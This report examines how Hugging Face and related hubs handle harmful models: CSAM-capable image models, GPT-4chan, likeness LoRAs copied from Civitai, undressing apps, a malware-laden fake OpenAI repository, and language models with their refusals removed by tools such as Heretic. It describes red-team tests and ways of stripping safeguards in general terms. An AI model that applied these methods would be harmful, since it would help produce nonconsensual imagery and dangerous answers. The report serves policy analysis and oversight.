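A hub that wanted to remove exact copies could find them fairly easily by fingerprinting the file. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, suggested in 2023 that companies fingerprint misused models as they already fingerprint abusive images, and said that nobody was doing so. A fingerprint of Runway's file would match identical copies but not converted or fine-tuned versions. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on 1.5, many of them made for explicit content, and said that people were misusing such models to make explicit images of real people.

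Thorn reports that versions of the model which hobbyists had trained further on adult material remained the most popular means of producing AI-generated CSAM in the offender communities it monitors. Thorn is not a neutral observer, since it campaigns for the removal of such models and supplied a tool for the Stanford study. But it also thinks, awkwardly for its campaign, that even careful filtering by the original developers would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists had been equally careful. Visualignment published a version of 1.5 with extra training to make its images safer, and a March 2025 copy of its Hugging Face page shows 14 downloads in the previous month.

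## What Hugging Face can remove or restrict, and how it has decided

Hugging Face kept distributing Stable Diffusion 1.5 for eight months after the Stanford report, until Runway deleted its own copy. Hugging Face could have removed that copy itself, because its *Terms of Service* (2022) let it take down a user's content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it had a concern. A model removed from Hugging Face will be hard for many people to find. The site holds more than 3 million models and has over 18 million users, according to the chipmaker Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the company.

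### From a warning label to an account ban

Hugging Face's mildest tool is the "Not For All Audiences" tag, which warns visitors that a repository (the page and files for one model) contains violent or sexual material but doesn't stop them from downloading it. Hugging Face can also ask the uploader to change something, or lower the model's ranking so that fewer people come across it, though anyone who has the address can still download the same files.

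Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* includes gating among the steps for high-risk models. If someone later finds a problem with a gated model, its owner has a list of people to warn. Most models on the site have no such list because, as Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* points out, anyone can download them without an account.

Hugging Face can also disable access to a model or remove it. Disabling is sometimes temporary. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told the owners of an app on the site that images in its gallery broke the content policy. The owners could still edit the app, and no-mad offered to reinstate it once they had removed the images or added safeguards.

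The last step is to suspend or close the uploader's account, which prevents further uploads under that name but does little about files already shared. Under the 2022 terms, Hugging Face makes reasonable efforts to delete a closed account's repositories within 90 days, but does not delete copies that other users have made.

### What the policy forbids and who decides

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas' archive of it, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, had recorded no change by October 2026. The policy bans unlawful content, any sexual material involving minors, non-consensual sexual content, and the publication of other people's private information. Before uploading a model, users must take steps to reduce the risk of others using it to make child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material".

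ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* contains the rules most relevant to a cybersecurity finding. They cover content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". The word "generate" is difficult to apply to a language model because almost any good coding model can write malware if a user gets past its safeguards. Read literally, the rule would ban much of what is on the site. It could also be read more narrowly, as banning only models that somebody made or advertised for writing malware.

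In practice Hugging Face seems to use the narrower reading, though not always consistently. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones remained. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged to indicate that their makers had removed the safeguards. Such a model isn't necessarily good at hacking, which is one reason the tag alone can't show whether it breaks the rule. None of these rules specifies how much help with an attack is too much.

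A clause described in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* lets Hugging Face moderate content outside the listed categories if developments in AI create new risks. A finding about a dangerous capability would fit this clause well, but whoever submits the finding can't predict what Hugging Face will do with it.

Users can report a repository from a menu on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, they choose between an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, and "other", and add a description. The report then opens a public discussion. This is sensible for complaints about a misleading description, but it is a poor way to report that a model gives working instructions for a weapon, because everyone could read the report as soon as Hugging Face's staff could. The company also accepts some reports privately, as it did with the app's gallery.

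Hugging Face's team reviews reports and chooses the response. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company by email and, as ConductAtlas records, may then take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body under the EU's Digital Services Act. Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith. Staff sometimes explain a decision in the discussion attached to a repository, where outsiders can read it. In other cases, the public has learned the reasons only because journalists or researchers asked.

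### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had few of these rules when it faced an early test in the summer of 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He then used the model to run a chatbot that posted more than 30,000 times on the same board before he shut it off. He uploaded the model to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan, and visitors could download it or try it in their browser.

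Gorwa and Veale (2024) reconstruct what happened from the model's public discussion page in *Moderating model marketplaces*. A graduate student gave the demo harmless tweets and reported that it replied to one with a racial slur and turned another, probably about climate change, into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Three days after the model went online, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that he did not support the experiment, but he was willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added clearer warnings and switched off the browser demo and one-click deployment.

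Those conditions would have prevented casual use of the model while letting researchers download it, for example to develop software that detects hate speech. But Hugging Face's staff then decided to block access altogether. The company had no content policy that covered the case, so they could not point to a rule Kilcher had broken. One user objected that "a model is a tool", which leaves open whether its maker, host or user should answer for what it does.

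GPT-4chan was an easier case than most. Kilcher had published a video of himself misusing the model, and anyone could reproduce its behaviour in the demo within minutes. Hugging Face did not have to work out whether an expert could do harm with the model, or compare it with other ways of doing the same harm. Even so, the company soon changed its mind about the right response.

### Xi Jinping and Joe Biden

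Hugging Face later removed several models that imitated the singing voice of Chinese president Xi Jinping. A co-founder explained one of the removals by saying that the model relied on other software whose terms prohibited political use, and that impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that models doing essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice were still online. China had recently blocked Hugging Face, which the company called "regrettable", so 404 Media asked whether the company was treating Xi more favourably. The co-founder's reasons do not explain the difference, because Biden had presumably not consented either and a ban on political uses of the underlying software would apply equally to both presidents.

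Uneven reporting may explain the difference. A hub that depends on reports will remove the models people complain about and leave similar ones that nobody has mentioned. Showing political favouritism would require evidence that Hugging Face knew about the Biden models and chose to keep them. But uneven reporting is also a serious fault if the purpose is to act on findings, because a model that attracts critics may be removed while a more dangerous one with fewer visitors stays up.

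The case also shows how hard it is to judge a model by its subject alone. A model that makes Xi sing could be used for a harmless joke, political satire or a faked speech. One of the removed models had "WinnieThePooh" in its name, a common way of mocking Xi, so it was most likely satire. Because the policy emphasizes consent, Hugging Face has a reason to remove all such models, including satires of powerful people who wouldn't agree to them.

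### A fake OpenAI model with real malware

In May 2026 Hugging Face acted much faster. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's release of Privacy Filter. The fake repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a program included in the files. The program first produced fake training output to look legitimate. On Windows computers, it then opened a hidden process and downloaded a second program, which stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots.

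The repository had reached the top of the trending list by the time Hugging Face disabled it, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes recorded in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The number of people who ran the malware is unknown and may be far smaller than the download count.

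The 18 hours are the time the page took to gain those numbers, not the time Hugging Face took to respond. HiddenLayer wrote in its first notice, on the afternoon of 7 May, that the repository was still trending. In a version updated at 4:14 a.m. Pacific time the next day, it reported that Hugging Face's security team had confirmed a breach of its terms and removed the repository. Hugging Face therefore responded quickly once the right people had the evidence, but prevention had failed. Another account had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical code on 24 April. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, but Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that the company's documentation still tells users to be careful.

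Staff can check a claim like HiddenLayer's by running the file on an isolated computer and seeing whether it sends passwords to a stranger. They don't have to settle hard questions about AI. No honest user needs that file, and the attempt to pass it off as OpenAI's work leaves little doubt that the harm was intended. The malicious part was also an ordinary program stored next to the model, so Hugging Face did not have to judge the weights.

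Suppose instead that a researcher reports that a model can help beginners break into industrial control systems. Hugging Face would need to know whether the model's instructions work, how much skill the researcher supplied through the prompts, and whether a beginner could get the same help from a textbook or another model. A proper test might require specialists and equipment that a hub doesn't have. If the finding held up, someone would still have to weigh the risk against the model's value to people who defend those systems, and competent reviewers could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

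A warning about malware can also help after the takedown, because anyone who ran the fake OpenAI program will want to follow HiddenLayer's advice to wipe their computer and change every password. People who want a model to help them carry out attacks have no such reason to heed a warning about it.

### Between platform law and AI law

Gorwa and Veale argue that hubs like Hugging Face, which they call model marketplaces, are not clearly covered by either the main laws on online platforms or those on AI. Platform law developed around posts, pictures and videos, which a moderator can inspect to decide whether they are unlawful. A model can contain such content, because it may memorise parts of its training data, but it is also a tool, and most of the harm it does depends on what users later ask it to do. Laws on AI concentrate on the companies that develop or use a system, and a hub usually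 does neither. As a result, they write, hubs were governing themselves without clear legal guidance.

GPT-4chan supports this argument well. The problem was what the model would produce and where people might post it, and Hugging Face had to invent a response. In the Xi case, the co-founder relied on private rules, including the licence of another party's software, and 404 Media found that the company had not applied them evenly. Gorwa and Veale had noticed this reliance on licences more generally and thought it creative but possibly unsustainable. A hub would need to read and enforce thousands of licences written by other people, some of whom may not care whether anyone follows them.

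The malware case fits Gorwa and Veale's description less well. When an uploader hides a password stealer in a file, Hugging Face is in much the same position as any other software host, and it could reach the obvious decision without working out how models differ from other software. The gap they identify is therefore narrower than their description may suggest. It is widest when a hub has to judge what people could do with a model that contains nothing unlawful.

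Since 2022, Hugging Face has also filled part of the gap by writing a detailed policy and accepting outside dispute settlement. An uploader whose model is removed now has somewhere to complain. But these procedures don't specify what evidence should be enough to remove a capable model, and a hub still needs someone who can judge that evidence, whatever its legal duties. Gorwa and Veale want platforms to act as a "careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point". Hugging Face came closest to that in the malware case, where the facts were simple and a specialist firm had already established them.

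### The case for permissiveness

Hugging Face prefers to intervene rarely. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* encourages users and repository owners to settle conflicts in public discussions, with staff stepping in "only when necessary". The company hosts millions of repositories and could hardly examine each one in depth before publication. A long approval process would also be hardest on students and independent researchers, who have no legal department to help them through it.

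Irene Solaiman, the company's head of public policy, defended this approach on TechCrunch's Equity podcast in November 2026. Clubic reports her as saying that Hugging Face has to be permissive with its contributors, even if a few troublemakers cause problems for the rest. She worried that repeated attacks would force open platforms to let only verified members publish models, or to check developers' profiles before giving them certain features. Open-source AI might then become more closed just as governments and companies were starting to support it. Hugging Face has chosen to expand its monitoring and tighten security on its own network, but Solaiman conceded that smaller platforms may not be able to afford this.

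She was talking mainly about break-ins, after OpenAI's agents had got into Hugging Face's systems in July and attackers had hit several other AI platforms in October. Her argument is a good reason to be lenient about who may upload, but a weaker reason to keep distributing a model after someone has shown it to be dangerous. A hub could let anonymous newcomers publish and still act firmly on a well-supported finding, as Hugging Face did with the malware.

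The July attack also gave Hugging Face a practical argument for open weights. Co-founder Thomas Wolf said that when the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their safeguards blocked the work. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the team tried several before switching to an open model, which it could adapt and run on its own machines. Wolf acknowledged that the same properties can help attackers. His example makes a strong case that defenders need quick access to such models in an emergency. But a gate could admit security teams in advance, so the example does not show that everyone must be able to download every model anonymously.

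Delangue goes further than either colleague. In November 2026 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero and presented open models as part of the answer to AI's risks. Exame notes that this is a personal estimate, and it comes from the head of a company whose business depends on open models. His view also matters because someone who thinks extreme risks are negligible will probably ask for more evidence before removing a model because of them.

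### Nvidia's agreement to buy the hub

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to $1 billion to staff who stay, according to PYMNTS. The deal had not closed by late November, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Two people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* said the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* (24 November 2026) still listed the inquiry as pending.

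Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), critics replied that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) adds that Nvidia would learn which models and datasets are gaining popularity, information its competitors would also like to have. Delangue had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalls his view that "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI".

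Defenders of the deal think it would strengthen American open-source AI against Chinese competition. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep the site neutral, because developers could leave if it became a shop for Nvidia's products. Huang said Nvidia's money and engineers could also improve safety and model evaluation. Hugging Face would need that help if it wanted to check findings about dangerous capabilities itself.

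The purchase would also affect how people see the hub's decisions about dangerous models, though most of the debate about it concerns chips and competition. Huang says Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. If a researcher reported a serious fault in one of those models, Nvidia would be both the model's developer and the hub's owner. Nvidia also earns money when people run large models, whoever made them, and a popular model with a dangerous capability may still lead to many chip sales. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Nvidia was among the companies that signed an open letter in July urging the US government not to ban open-weight models.

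Huang's promises of openness do not cover how Hugging Face would handle a report against Nvidia, its owner. This does not mean that Nvidia would suppress a finding. Hugging Face signed the same letter and already has its own commercial reasons to keep models online. An independent reviewer for reports against Nvidia would cost the company little and would make a decision to leave a model up easier to trust. The promises also depend on who runs Nvidia. When Huang resigned in November, Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported concern about whether his successor would keep his strategy. He returned as chief executive within two weeks.

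### Copies outside the hub's control

Whoever owns Hugging Face, it cannot remove or restrict private copies or torrents like the one that spread LLaMA. People can also upload a model's files to ModelScope, a hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba, or to any other site that accepts them. Because China has blocked Hugging Face, many developers there already depend on other sources, and a removal from Hugging Face may not affect them.

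Models banned from other hubs can also end up on Hugging Face. When Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users saved thousands of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

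## Likeness models banned on Civitai reappear on Hugging Face

Civitai announced its ban on models of real people in May 2025, and by July users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names that hid who they depicted. A year later, researchers found that most of the models behind popular image-editing apps on Hugging Face would undress a person in a photograph without needing a model of that person. Hugging Face has more power over the apps, which run on its own servers, than over the copied models.

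### How a likeness file works

An image generator can draw people in general, but it may not be able to reproduce a particular person's likeness. A user can add that ability by fine-tuning the generator on photographs of the person, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights to use with them.

Suppose one layer of the generator holds its weights in a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Ordinary fine-tuning could change all one million numbers. LoRA instead trains two smaller tables, one with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and the other with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying them gives a full-sized table of corrections, which the software adds to the original weights. The user trains and stores only 16,000 numbers for that layer, so the file is small enough to share easily. Anyone who wants pictures of the person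 must load the file together with a suitable generator.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that many makers of these files had used as few as 20 photographs. The person in them does not have to cooperate or even know. One tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes.

A hub has trouble judging a likeness model because the harm may come from combining it with a particular generator. The likeness model can supply a woman's face while the generator supplies the nudity. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025) reports that most of the files it examined were explicitly meant for use with two pornographic generators. But people could also use likeness models for political satire, and the copies on Hugging Face included two models of Vladimir Putin.

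### How many there were

Before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues listed every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, with about 14.9 million downloads between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. An initial check showed that models with this tag almost always produced realistic pictures of an identifiable person, so they treated all of them as deepfake generators. The count leaves out untagged models and any that people shared privately.

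The study's estimate that 96% of deepfake models depict women comes from a smaller sample. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open-weight image generator. They discarded the least-used ones and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They judged 2,083 to be deepfake models, and 2,008 of those appeared from their names to depict a woman. Among the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 depicted only women.

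Many of the people depicted were film stars and musicians, but more than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any pictures. They also could not see what users did with the files, so the download figures do not show how many sexual images people made. About 5,000 of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", while very few had "nude" or "nsfw". Uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them. A model could stay on the site if the sample pictures on its page were tame.

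### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai ended this arrangement in May 2025 by banning the likeness models themselves. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (2025) reports that Civitai attributed the decision partly to new rules in Europe and the United States, where the Take It Down Act had just become law. Its payment processors had also been pressing it to change its policies because they did not want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography.

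A payment company can stop a site from accepting cards, which threatens the whole business, though it can't delete a model itself. It does not have to identify the person depicted or prove that a file is unlawful. Civitai sold its users a site currency called Buzz, and Hawkins and colleagues found that makers of celebrity models received tips worth only about $1,500 in total. The models may have been worth more to Civitai for the visitors they attracted, but probably not enough to risk losing card payments.

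Payment companies were therefore more effective than the people depicted, who could ask Civitai to remove models of themselves but had to find them first. The companies could also force a site to drop lawful material, and an uploader has no obvious way to appeal to a card processor. Neither 404 Media nor Transformer reports payment companies putting similar pressure on Hugging Face.

### The move to Hugging Face

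Users began saving models before Civitai announced the ban. 404 Media traced the effort to a Discord chat group that formed earlier in May, when Civitai said payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. Civitai then gave the original uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and the copying sped up. By July the group had hundreds of members and a program for moving models to Hugging Face in batches. Transformer found that a few Hugging Face accounts had uploaded much of the material.

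The uploaders gave the copies names like "LORA" and "Test model", so a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face would not find them. The group also built a website where people could look up a deleted Civitai model and follow a link to its new address.

404 Media found the copies with help from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had recorded at least 50,000 likeness models that Civitai deleted, along with each file's digital fingerprint. Checking this list against the group's website led to more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 there in December 2024, though they counted only Stable Diffusion and Flux models with a minimum number of downloads.

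Hugging Face could have used the fingerprints on the Zurich list to find exact copies, whatever their pages were called. 404 Media asked the company whether and how it would moderate the models, but received no answer.

More than a week later the models were still online. Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models it had examined, including at least one that its maker had designed for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face removed some but left others up, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress had made at 15. It did not ban the main uploaders, and Transformer soon found many more such models under their accounts. A spokesperson said staff were always working to identify material that broke the rules, and asked people to report it on the site or by email. She did not say whether the company was looking for the remaining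 copies itself.

Hugging Face's rules may have made some of these decisions harder. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without "the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover almost any likeness model. By July 2025, 404 Media could find no rule that explicitly forbade such models. The content policy of April 2025 probably explains the difference. A model advertised for celebrity pornography still clearly breached that policy's rule on consent, but if a page was called "Test model", somebody at Hugging Face would have had to work out what the file did. This does not explain why Hugging Face left up models that Transformer had identified and that had explicit names or descriptions.

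### What the ban still reduced

Civitai's ban still had an effect after copies appeared on Hugging Face. The 5,000 copies 404 Media found were about a tenth of the models the Zurich researchers had listed as deleted. The true share may be higher, since the group was still uploading and some people had kept private copies. But users could no longer search Civitai for a name, compare sample pictures and pick a popular model, and they had to know that the archive website existed. The makers lost their audience on Civitai and the tips that came with it.

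When Civitai announced the ban, 404 Media predicted that it would significantly hamper the production of nonconsensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily". 404 Media's later article counts surviving files, so it cannot establish whether people made fewer images.

Some evidence suggests that the choices of a few hubs matter a great deal. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online comes from a small number of models, including the Wan 2 family, and that a few platforms distribute most of their variants. If the supply of likeness files is similarly concentrated, two or three large hubs acting together could make them much harder to find. But Civitai was one of those platforms, and its ban covered only models of real people. A user could still get a sexual video model there and look for a likeness file elsewhere, or make a new one with enough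 photographs.

Hugging Face could have limited the copying more easily by banning the handful of accounts that had uploaded so many of the models. This would have slowed the group down even if some members came back under new names. Uploads were also concentrated on Civitai, where one user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models in the Oxford count.

### Apps that need only a photograph

Hugging Face also offers apps, called Spaces, that visitors can use in a browser. In an image-editing app, a visitor uploads a picture and types the change they want. The model takes the person's appearance from the picture, so nobody has to train a likeness file.

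In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested nine models behind the image-editing apps that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked it, in one plain sentence, to make her topless. Seven complied. Nine models are too few to show how common the problem is across the site, but the result shows that a visitor would need no special skill or clever wording to make such an image.

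The researchers also checked whether app makers had added safeguards. They collected the most-liked apps in 14 categories and had a language model review the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the finished image for sexual content, and none checked the user's instruction or uploaded picture. The language model may have misread some code, and it would miss a filter run by an outside service, but it would have to be wrong about a great many apps to change the conclusion that most had no filter.

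To find out what users wanted, Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image-editing apps on Hugging Face for a week. They did not advertise the apps for sexual use, and every request returned an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests, 73% of which an AI model classified as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture, and in 95% of those cases the person was a woman. By another count, 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor, or roughly 50 in a week.

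The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because apps openly marketed for sexual use would attract more such requests. But the figure could be too high for ordinary editing apps, because people who received an error may have reworded their request and tried again. The researchers deliberately kept no information about users, so they could not tell whether one person had sent several versions. Still, even a much smaller share would mean that many people were using the apps this way.

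Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person, and the researchers could not determine how many of the other pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated. The likeness models on Civitai mainly depicted people with some public following, but an editing app works just as well on a private individual.

### Control over a running app

Deleting a likeness file does not stop downloaded copies from working. But Hugging Face has as much control over an app on its servers as the developer of a closed model has over that model, so it can pause the app or require a filter for every visitor. People with suitable hardware could still download the underlying model and run it themselves, but visitors without the equipment or skill could not.

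Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse this kind of request. Their owners run the models and chose to add safeguards, but running a model does not guarantee that its owner will add them. Grok, xAI's closed chatbot, produced undressed images of people earlier in 2026. xAI says it has since added filters, according to Blick's *Après Grok, Hugging Face visé pour ses dérives sur l'IA* (2026).

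AI Forensics told Hugging Face about its findings before publication. Senator Margaret Hassan described the company's reply to WIRED in a letter to Delangue, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some app makers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked the company to explain the technical obstacles and say how many apps it had removed, with answers due by 20 August.

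Hugging Face is right that a single filter would be hard to fit to more than a million apps written by different people, but it could test the apps without reading every user's request. In a 5 August update to its project page for *Unmoderated by Design*, AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that automatically finds apps capable of making nonconsensual intimate images. This suggests that Hugging Face could start by testing the most popular apps and pause those that fail until their makers add a filter. It would need to repeat the tests because makers can change their apps, and staff would have to review mistakes.

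App makers can also add a filter themselves at little cost. The *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1*, on Hugging Face, describes a small, free model that scores an editing instruction for the risk of producing such images. It reads only the instruction's text, so it can't recognise a child in the uploaded picture, and it works best in English. It would probably still catch many plain requests like the one AI Forensics used. The page showed 28 downloads in the previous month, so few app makers seem to have adopted it.

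### A complaint to every host

France's high commissioner for children quickly referred the AI Forensics report to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content. A Commission spokesman said officials were examining the findings and were ready to act (*Hugging Face: EU will gegen «Entkleidungs-KI» vorgehen*, 2026). An EU ban on nudification tools followed on 2 December (Euronews, *L’UE interdit les outils de « nudification »*, 2026).

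The people depicted still had no single place to complain. If a woman had persuaded Civitai to delete a model of her in 2024 and somebody had uploaded a saved copy to Hugging Face, she would have to find that copy, which might not mention her name, and send another report. If Hugging Face hosted several copies, it might remove only the ones whose addresses she supplied, as it did with some of the models that Transformer reported. She would have to start again if the file appeared on a third site.

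Hassan also asked Hugging Face how a person could report that one of its tools had produced intimate images of them. With an editing app, there is no model of the victim to find and report beforehand. The victim may learn of the picture only when somebody shows it to her, and she may not be able to tell which app made it.

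## Models stripped of their refusals: makers, hosts and sellers

Language models altered to answer harmful requests, usually labelled "abliterated" or "uncensored", have multiplied because people can cheaply edit the refusals out of published weights. A hub is less likely to hear from a victim of one of these models than from a woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself, because she has clear grounds for a complaint. The altered models depict nobody, and any harm comes later, from what users do with the answers.

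### How many there are

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by about May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News. NPR does not name the source of these counts. It also cites a finding by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, that abliterated models on the site outnumber those whose makers removed the safeguards by other methods.

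Stokel-Walker reported a July figure of more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", but didn't say who counted them. This figure covers a wider group than NPR's, so the difference between the two doesn't show how many models people added in between.

Broader searches had already found more in 2025. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 repositories of models with altered safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The totals differ mainly because the researchers used different definitions, so they don't form a single series.

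*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the most useful count for a hub that wants to remove these models. The researchers searched Hugging Face in several languages, including Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. They then used GPT-5 to narrow the 17,727 candidates to 12,360. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models, 8,164 were compressed copies, and the rest were merged models and datasets for removing safeguards. GPT-5 will have made some mistakes, but compressed copies clearly make up most of the supply, at about two-thirds. If the maker of an altered model deletes it, its compressed copies stay up until their uploaders or Hugging Face remove them.

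### The Financial Times and Alice investigation

In May 2026 the Financial Times published an investigation with Alice, a company that tests the safety of AI models for their developers. The newspaper used a program called Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reprinted in The Irish Times, 2026). The altered model then answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors, wrote code for stealing credit card details, and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

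These tests show that the models had stopped refusing, but not that their answers about poison and gas were accurate or gave a reader more than a library or search engine would. The abuse stories, however, are objectionable whether or not anyone acts on them.

Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used his program to make more than 3,500 models, and that users had downloaded them 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and they make his program look successful. The average is about 3,700 downloads per model, but the number of users may be lower because one person can download a model more than once.

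Alice did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub, which hosts Heretic, before sharing its findings with the newspaper. Security researchers normally warn a software company first so that it can fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. Meta and Google could not have fixed the copies already in circulation, so a delay would have protected few people. But advance notice would have let the two companies check the evidence and GitHub review the program before the newspaper publicized it.

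### The original developers

Google replied that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its open models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses its models before release and does not publish one it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk.

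Both answers concern what the companies do before publishing a model. That is reasonable, since they control every copy only until then. But neither company explained what it would do if somebody showed that an altered version of a published model was dangerous. Google also did not say whether its evaluations cover a model with its refusals removed.

After release, developers know little about how people use altered copies of their models, but they have some legal power over people who distribute them. After Meta's legal notice, the Heretic project removed its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled. The notice did not cover models that other people had made with its program, and a developer with a more permissive licence could not send one. The licence for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, allows commercial reuse, according to Fame Systems' *Cybersecurity & Protection*.

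### The toolmaker

Weidmann may have a better idea than Meta or Google of how many altered models exist, but he can't see what users ask them either. He could stop developing Heretic, and GitHub could take it down, but people who already have the program could keep using it. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps the security community. A program that only edits a model fits fairly comfortably within what that policy allows.

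Weidmann does not think the misuse is a reason to withdraw his program. He told NPR that AI models are tools, like search engines, and that criminals use them as they use other tools. He also objected to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable. He thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their advantage will become permanent. He is therefore working to keep Heretic publicly available even if hubs remove the models people make with it.

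Weidmann's complaint about a few companies is partly fair. Nobody elected their staff to decide which subjects a model may discuss, and some refusals are silly. But removing all refusals also removes the ones almost everybody would want to keep, so a user who wants a frank discussion of drug policy gets a model that will also help with a poisoning. It might be better to let users switch off particular refusals, though anyone with the weights could still remove the rest.

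Some evidence, most of it anecdotal, suggests that people with harmful aims have noticed these models. WXXI News reports that a user of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and that someone on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to a person planning scam calls. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries most about the encouragement these models can give users. He described altered models cheerfully praising a plan to build a bomb. Such praise might push an isolated person further towards violence even if the instructions were useless.

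### The uploaders and Hugging Face

The person who uploads an altered model often knows better than anyone else what it is for, because they write its description and may have tested it. Stokel-Walker found a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose page advertised it for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers claimed that in their tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what someone types. If that is true, the makers had already discovered the dangerous capability and were using it to advertise the model.

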